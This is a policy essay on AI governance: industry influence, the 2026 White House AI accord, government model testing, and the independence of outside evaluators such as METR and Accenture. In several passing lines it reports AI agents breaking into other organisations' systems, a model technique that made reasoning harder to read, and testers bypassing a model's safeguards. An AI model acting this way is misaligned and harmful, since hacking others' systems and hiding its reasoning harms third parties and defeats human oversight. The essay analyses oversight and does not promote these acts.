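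The split between the companies may matter more than any single race. One of Wei's interviewees called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer when every company tells them the same thing. The leading developers took opposite positions on state laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Europe's duties for general-purpose models all became law while much of the industry fought them, and the proposed freeze on state laws failed.

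The competing companies don't represent everyone, though. Both networks are enthusiastic about AI and depend largely on technology money. Public First also helped elect Wiener to Congress and gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, will now help write federal rules for Anthropic, whose money helped him win. His views on AI safety are much older than the donation, and it would be silly to say he was bought. But anyone who worries about Brockman's money should also worry at least a little about Anthropic's.

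### Do regulators need the industry's help?

Writing the rules without the companies carries risks too. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, asked three people about this in April. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that governments are so far behind that they often don't know what to ask. The companies know the most about new capabilities and about which tests work, and rules that ignore this knowledge could fail or do harm. Nathan Leamer called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length. Leamer has an interest in the answer because he runs Build American AI, the group that advertised for preemption. But Chilukuri reached a similar conclusion even though he complained that campaign money and the revolving door had ruined trust in such cooperation.

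Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, replied that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author", but that the government should collect as much information from them as possible. Everyone in the debate wanted officials to be informed, but they disagreed about whether a company that supplies the facts should also help decide what to do about them.

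The drafting histories suggest that we can distinguish expert advice from mere lobbying by asking whether a change depended on technical knowledge. OpenAI drew on its experience when it told European officials that it couldn't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and this probably improved the law. The 90 percent cut to New York's maximum penalty did not depend on such knowledge.

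## Do voluntary agreements between governments and AI companies earn public trust?

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text that became the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes the meeting as an effort to address Americans' fears about AI. In a later post, which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people "more confidence" in the technology.

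Reassurance helps the public only if the companies deserve its trust. Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, has long argued that the goal should be to trust only the trustworthy, not to trust more, because people who trust a fraudster would be better off suspicious. She counts people as trustworthy when they are competent, honest and reliable in a particular task. A parent might trust a teacher to teach a child to read but not to drive the school bus. Similarly, someone could sensibly trust a developer to keep its chatbot polite but not to keep its agents out of other people's computers.

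On O'Neill's view, anyone who wants trust should provide evidence that people can use to judge them. A company's signature on a voluntary agreement is evidence only if an unreliable company would have been less likely to sign. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{signed})}{P(\text{unreliable}\mid\text{signed})}=\frac{P(\text{reliable})}{P(\text{unreliable})}\times\frac{P(\text{signed}\mid\text{reliable})}{P(\text{signed}\mid\text{unreliable})}$$

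Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is reliable. If 95 percent of reliable companies and 90 percent of unreliable ones would sign an agreement, a signature raises that chance to about 51 percent. If an auditor would pass 90 percent of reliable companies but only 30 percent of unreliable ones, a published pass would raise it from 50 to 75 percent. An agreement therefore deserves public confidence almost entirely for the checks it leads to.

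### What the companies agreed to

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. They agreed that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely "and in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". The text then describes four layers of control:

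- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

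The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the signatories commit to them whether or not a law requires it.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Each company picks its own auditor, and the accord doesn't define what makes one independent. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The company doesn't have to publish the report, so the public could learn that an audit took place without learning that the company had failed it.

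Some descriptions made the accord sound stronger than it is. Sanger (2026) reported in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the companies had agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, also spoke of an evaluator inside the companies. The accord's text calls only for an external auditor or evaluator, who could work entirely off-site.

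The wording is also soft. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks objects to the statement that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody could prove a breach. This objection is mostly right, but it overlooks the companies' vague promise that they "are committed to doing this".

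The accord has since become a little less vague. On December 3 the White House met the signatories and announced some target dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet. The list includes no date for publishing the auditors' findings.

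### Who wrote it, and what it replaced

The day after the signing, Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had sat next to each other at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that five people who knew about the meeting confirmed the account to Politico. Two of them added that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

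Zuckerberg told reporters that this was an accord "the whole industry could come to". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Yet Microsoft had already agreed to let British and American government testers review its models before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. So whether a company signed is a poor guide to its attitude to scrutiny.

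A company can draft a good policy, and officials had some say in this one. The stalling of an alternative plan, for an industry-funded regulator, is better evidence of capture. In September, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk had spoken to Trump about that plan and stalled it. By the end of the month, all three had signed an agreement with no regulator, which two of them had organised.

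This comes close to meeting Carpenter's standard for corrosive capture. A stronger policy was under discussion, the companies acted deliberately, and the outcome shifted in their favor. It is less certain that they caused the shift, because Trump had been calling fears of AI a hoax and might have rejected the regulator anyway. But his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were pushing for more scrutiny, so the White House had not yet decided when the companies weighed in. A critic would also have to show that an industry-funded regulator would have served the public better, which is likely but not obvious.

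### Can anyone enforce it?

In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the accord does not solve the basic problem because the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is less critical, concluding that self-regulation could work if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

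The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers the accord. It argues that companies can adjust their controls as the technology changes and hire a capable auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the audits could also help a court decide whether a company was reckless or unlucky. Cato's main answer to the criticism that the accord lacks enforcement is the FTC, which polices deceptive business practices as well as competition. A company that publicly promises an audit and never has one may be deceiving its customers.

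The FTC could probably use the accord against a company that hired no auditor or never set up a board committee, because either failure would be easy to prove. It would have much more trouble acting against a company with weak controls, since the accord requires "robust" controls without defining the word. For a first deceptive practice, the agency also generally gets an order telling the company to stop, and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order.

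Cato also complains that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that this amounts to capture through barriers to entry, and that the accord's real value to the signatories is the line about future laws. If Congress copies the four layers, the six companies will already comply with rules they wrote, while their smaller competitors will have to build the same systems from scratch. Congress could realistically do so, because the FRONTIER Act, a bill before it, already contains many of the accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

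Writing existing practice into law would still have some value. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier developer ignored the accord, and a statute would bind that developer too. A coverage threshold could exempt small firms. The greater danger is that Congress would copy the vague parts too and leave the companies to decide at their regular meetings what "robust" means. Company leaders had already proposed a shared standards framework at the 2026 G7 meeting. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept the offer only if they and civil society help set the standards and the standards bind the companies.

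The accord asks for less than Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly demanded. AI Central claims this is true of every signatory, but Meta and Nvidia had been arguing for light-touch regulation all along. An agreement that needed all six signatures was likely to be close to what the most reluctant company would accept.

### What happened to the 2023 promises

President Biden tried a similar approach in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more companies joined later. Those commitments were stronger than the 2026 accord in one respect. The companies promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits and on their safety evaluations, as Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments are a Game Changer* describes. But Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can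 Make Recent AI Commitments Count* calls the text vague about accountability, enforcement and timelines. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

A year later, MIT Technology Review's *How's AI self-regulation going?* (2024) asked the original seven companies what they had done and checked their answers with outside experts. It found some progress, including more red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults), watermarking of AI-generated content and safety research, but also that companies could change their policies at any time without real consequences.

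In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping each of the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the researchers counted only public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security measures in detail. A confidential check by a public body could have settled the question, but the 2023 commitments didn't include one.

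Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew voluntary promises wouldn't be enough. So Biden followed them in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers to share some safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the binding requirement after less than 15 months.

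### Letting the government test the models

Government testing gives the public better evidence than a promise, because the testers don't work for the company. Britain set up the first national institute for this purpose, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Companies choose whether to let it test their models, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given it access to a model before release.

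By that November the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that they could routinely get around its safeguards. Voluntary testing can therefore produce results that few companies would choose to advertise. But a company that dislikes one report can refuse access to its next model, which gives the testers a reason to soften their criticism.

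The American government tried to set up a firmer arrangement in 2026, after advances in AI hacking alarmed officials. Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* (2026) reported in May that Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government 90 days before release. Trump dropped the order at the last minute. According to Hindustan Times, Wiles told colleagues that David Sacks had talked Trump out of it in a phone call. Kahn's (2026) headline, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the reversal to a wider group.

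Wiles and Bessent persuaded Trump to sign a slimmed-down version in June. It sets up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and provides for classified benchmarks, according to a summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Slimming it down may be another case of corrosive capture, though a voluntary 90-day wait would have been easy to ignore.

In August the White House discussed the review with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies but kept the rules private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asked for the framework to be published. It argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules and that the public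 must be able to oversee the government too.

There is a good case for classifying a benchmark, since its questions could help someone plan a cyberattack. It is much harder to justify hiding which companies must submit a model, when they must submit it, or what happens if it does badly. A government that withholds those rules is asking for the kind of trust O'Neill warns against, because people have no evidence for judging the companies or the reviewers.

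| Arrangement | Who checks | What the public sees | If a company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The companies, with some outside testing | Company reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | No penalty of its own; possibly an FTC case |
| UK AI Security Institute testing | Government scientists | Some test results | The company can refuse access |
| June 2026 order | The federal government | Not even the rules, as of August | Participation is voluntary |
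| White House accord, September 2026 | An auditor whom the company picks | A process for internal controls, but no audit reports | No penalty of its own; possibly an FTC case |

### When officials have the upper hand

The government used its investigative powers as well as voluntary agreements. On September 30, the day after the signing, the FTC disclosed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for weeks. AI Central reports that the agency is investigating how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about the incidents, and that it planned to compel testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which examined several of the incidents. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas.

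An agency with subpoena power can obtain documents that companies would not hand over under any voluntary agreement. It can also check whether a company's public account of an incident matched its internal one, which is close to a direct test of honesty. But FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case or reaches a settlement.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Ferguson, the FTC's chair, and three other officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the force answers directly to Trump and Wiles and that its task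 is to keep America ahead in AI. Ferguson is therefore investigating companies that he has also been told to help compete. He has been openly suspicious of them, which is somewhat reassuring, but a successor might not be.

The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around February 1, 2027 if counted from the announcement. The companies have until January 31 to put minimum standards in place under the accord. If the force and the companies both use all their time, the report will appear before anyone can tell whether the accord has made a difference. The force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, so its report could at least draw on more people than the accord did.

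Officials can gain power over companies without any law by asking for favours that a company can't safely refuse, though people who worry about capture usually imagine a weak government and a strong company. A frontier developer wants government contracts, permission to export, and leniency from antitrust and consumer agencies. When the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic had to weigh these interests along with the merits of the request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes the request as the beginning of government control over deployment.

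The request may well have been wise, since officials seem to have feared that the wrong people would get access to the model's hacking ability. But a company can't appeal a request as it could an order, and officials don't have to give the public a reason. The pressure is sometimes much heavier, as in early 2026, when the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Cato cites that dispute as proof that unlimited discretion invites abuse, along with the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which it treats as a market ban in practice.

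Cato adds that nobody knows what the government may do under the accord to a company whose controls it considers inadequate, or whether a clean audit would protect that company. A statute would have to settle these questions, and so would restrain officials as well as companies. Without one, the companies avoid penalties and the White House keeps its freedom to reward and punish, which may be one reason neither side hurried to replace the accord with a law.

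This leverage also makes the signatures harder to interpret. A company may have signed because it had helped to design a weak agreement, or because publicly refusing a president would have been unwise. After signing, Amodei did not sound as if he had got what he wanted. He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

### Has any agreement changed what people think?

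Mehta told NPR that the companies' biggest incentive to keep their word is that people avoid technology they distrust, and that polls showed widespread scepticism. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Voluntary agreements therefore rely on a government that most Americans doubt to vouch for companies that most also doubt.

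In a Pew survey from the spring of 2025, 44 percent of Americans trusted the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively and 47 percent didn't. Fifty-four percent of Republicans trusted it to do so, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Some respondents were probably expressing their opinion of the president. O'Neill distrusts polls for a related reason. They record general attitudes, whereas sensible people trust a particular institution to do a particular thing.

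Gallup and Bentley University have repeatedly asked Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which allows a rough comparison of trust before and after the 2023 commitments. The share who answered "a lot" or "some" was 21 percent in May 2023, two months before the White House ceremony, 23 percent in the spring of 2024, and 31 percent in May 2025. The two-point rise over the year that included the commitments could be sampling error. Most of the increase came in the following year, during which Trump revoked Biden's order.

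These figures are no evidence that the commitments made people more trusting, but they don't rule it out either. The question covers every business that uses AI, from banks to supermarkets, and many respondents had probably never heard of the commitments. Growing familiarity with chatbots could easily explain the later rise.

All of these surveys came before the agents' break-ins of 2026, so they can't measure the effect of the accord. Even a poll that asked the same question in August and October 2026 would have trouble isolating that effect. As Basu notes, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. News of the FTC investigation followed the next day, and then an election campaign full of advertisements about AI. If trust in the companies fell that autumn,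 people may have been reacting to these events rather than to the accord.

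## Are the outside evaluators of AI companies independent?

Passing an audit is good evidence that a company is reliable only if an unreliable company would probably have failed. In the earlier example, an auditor passed 90 percent of reliable companies and 30 percent of unreliable ones, so a pass raised the chance that a company was reliable from 50 to 75 percent. If that auditor is afraid of upsetting clients and passes 85 percent of unreliable companies, a pass raises the chance to only about 51 percent, but the company can still advertise it.

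Disclosure laws have the same weakness. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but someone has to look inside the company to check that they do. Under the White House accord, each company picks the auditor who does this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the complaint is accurate.

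A company can influence its evaluation by choosing an evaluator it expects to be gentle, limiting what the evaluator sees, or editing the report. Evaluators who hope to work for the company later may also avoid writing anything harsh. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes a mild case. Epoch AI, a research group, built a mathematics test with OpenAI's money, under a contract that kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and answers. Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated, but Epoch's lead mathematician couldn't vouch for the score until Epoch had run its own test on problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

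Suppose future work for a developer is worth $V$ to an evaluator, and a critical report raises the chance of losing that work by $d$. A lenient report has a probability $p$ of coming to light, which would cost the evaluator $L$ in lost reputation. Leniency then pays when

$$d\,V > p\,L$$

If $V$ is \$10 million and $d$ is 40 percentage points, criticism costs the evaluator \$4 million on average. If exposure would cost \$20 million, leniency is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is at least 20 percent. That chance is probably low in AI, because few other outsiders see enough of a frontier developer to catch a lenient evaluator. $V$ can also include benefits other than money, since a nonprofit that charges no fees can still fear losing access to unreleased models.

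### The auditors of Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when these incentives change. Their 2013 article, "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms", describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required the plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

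Under that system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. When the researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements, they found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. They also sent engineers to re-check a random sample of readings, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly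 under the new rules, so the old system was evidently leading ordinary auditors to report falsely.

In the inequality, random assignment and the common pool brought $d$ close to zero, and the re-checks raised $p$. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

The common pool would be the easiest to apply to AI. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their size, and no evaluator would lose income by criticising one of them. Random assignment is harder because it needs several capable evaluators, and very few organisations can currently assess whether a frontier model might escape its developer's control. Random assignment would also expose each company's secrets to more outsiders.

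Re-checking would work less well for AI models than for chimney emissions, which different engineers should measure at roughly the same level and can compare with a legal limit. Nobody has settled which tests to use on AI models, so two competent evaluators can disagree about the same one. A re-check could catch an evaluator who invented results or skipped a test, but not easily one who chose tests that the model was likely to pass. Gujarat's plants also had a regulator that could punish them for bad readings. American AI developers mostly don't, so honest evaluation might inform the public without improving the models much.

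### Six people from METR

Anthropic has gone further than its competitors in giving evaluators access. Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan for slowing AI development. Outside testers usually get a few weeks with a nearly finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators are supposed to add to this by observing a model during training, following the decisions about its release and talking to the employees who make those decisions.

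On October 15 Anthropic announced that the first of its outside evaluators had started work. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a substitute for publishing everything. Publishing some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators, who give the public their reasoned conclusions. This deals fairly well with the problem of redactions in disclosure laws.

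The evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. Six of its staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

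Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | Nobody named so far | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

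These terms are better than they might have been. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The terms are also much better than what METR had before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's earlier work with developers as informal pilots and says METR had no formal arrangements for evaluating their models.

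The exclusion of model architecture may matter a lot. Developers now monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out. A new architecture could let a model do more of that reasoning internally, where nobody can read it, and an evaluator who can't look at the architecture would have trouble warning the public in time. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion is that METR also works with its competitors and a leak would be damaging. The company itself decides when METR needs to know architectural details. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that it generally tries to share them, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

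The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warns that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He calls the arrangement a pilot and thinks people should treat its findings as pilot results.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a government agency, so a bank can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Even bank examiners can lose their independence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. His report described examiners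 who had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. They had legal powers and government salaries, but they spent their working days among bankers. This is called cultural capture, and it could easily happen to evaluators who work inside an AI company. Rotating the staff would help, although each newcomer would need months to learn how the company works.

### METR's funders and friends

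David Sacks gave few details when he complained about METR's ties to Anthropic, but other critics have supplied some. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which was run by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), relying on the New York Post, reports that Christiano once shared a house with Dario Amodei. The American Conservative says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario's sister Daniela. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) says that METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

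METR says that it is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. The rule on employees used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

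Open Philanthropy isn't on METR's list of supporters, but the list is incomplete. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR. The grants are a real connection, but they are old and small compared with the $71 million that METR announced in August 2026 it had raised in six months.

Stronger evidence comes from METR's own list, which includes gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. As Townhall points out, the fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. METR's ban on gifts from AI companies' employees doesn't cover investors, although an investor may have more to gain from a favorable report than an ordinary employee does. Tallinn was funding work on the dangers of AI long before Anthropic existed, so he probably isn't giving money to get favorable reports. But METR could close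 this gap by extending its ban to large shareholders.

METR also accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. These are valuable to an organisation that tests models. Losing them, or losing access to unreleased models, would hurt METR even though neither is a cash payment.

Most of these ties run through people who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. If shared beliefs bias METR, they should make it exaggerate the risk that models will escape human control. That would make METR a poor choice for a company that wanted to hide such a risk, but a company that wanted heavy rules to keep out competitors might welcome an alarming report. METR's beliefs are therefore mainly a reason to suspect entry-barrier capture. Leniency is more likely to come from its dependence on access. Shared beliefs can also narrow what an evaluator tests. An organisation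 founded to study loss of control is unlikely to find out whether a model discriminates against job applicants.

METR's published work gives some evidence about how it behaves. In its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, METR (2026) listed five redactions. It thought that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. Anthropic had withheld four of the passages to protect intellectual property, and METR accepted those labels, though it noted that one passage was really just commercially sensitive. Anthropic had withheld the fifth for public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. This kind of checking is useful, but readers still have to trust METR about what the redacted passages contain.

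A study of several developers in early 2026 had looser terms. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw partway through, and could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR noted a redaction only when it thought the change mattered a great deal to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were left out without any note. The option to withdraw gives a company leverage throughout the study, and readers cannot see its effect.

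The best test of whether METR favours Anthropic would be to compare how it treats Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was very embarrassing for OpenAI. In September Anthropic announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. If METR examines those incidents as thoroughly and describes them as bluntly, its ties to Anthropic will look much less important.

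### What Accenture is paid

Accenture, a consulting company, is Anthropic's other prominent evaluator. Anthropic wrote that it expected each company to put $1 billion or more into developing this kind of evaluation, and Accenture describes the same sums as investment in AI safety. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, which differs from what the companies announced. They gave expected spending rather than a contractual commitment, half of the total is Accenture's own money, and neither company has said how much of Anthropic's half will go to Accenture.

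The suspicion behind the claim is reasonable, though, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying for now but would prefer state or pooled funding in the long run. METR, by contrast, was to pay for its own pilot. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, of any Anthropic customer. Accenture also sells AI advice to thousands of businesses, so a report that frightened them would be bad for both companies.

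If Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in five equal yearly payments, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture could afford to lose that. But the work belongs to Faculty, a much smaller AI business that Accenture bought, and Faculty's managers might be much more reluctant to lose their best-known client.

The audited company picks and pays the auditor here, as in the system that failed in Gujarat. Reputation may discipline Accenture better than it disciplined Gujarat's small environmental auditors, because a big firm has more to lose from a scandal. But Arthur Andersen was also a big firm with a reputation to protect when it approved Enron's accounts.

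### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator learns a great deal by talking to employees, so its independence does little good if they are afraid to talk to it. On September 12, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to expanding outside evaluators' access. Within three weeks, the company had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

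Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It didn't publish the details or link the dismissals to contact with METR.

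The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Both deny leaking anything. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked.

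*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. On September 1, the news site The Information published a story about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made its reasoning harder to read, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another safety nonprofit whom METR had hired to help read the agents' logs. They asked to see the employees' phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni and Korbak say the company cited those messages as a reason for firing them. OpenAI says Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information and has since joined METR's staff.

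We can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal reasons, and a company that opens its records to outsiders needs rules about how people talk to them. Disappearing messages make a leak harder to rule out, even if they are common in Silicon Valley. But three people who had pushed for more outside scrutiny lost their jobs at the same hour, with nothing in writing. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their parting letter, but that it would have said so even if it disagreed.

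Whichever conversation got Korbak fired, the effect on METR may be the same, because employees who don't know which one it was will probably be careful in all of them. Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid" to be honest with auditors, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. SB 53's whistleblower protections may not help, because they don't cover reports to an outside evaluator.

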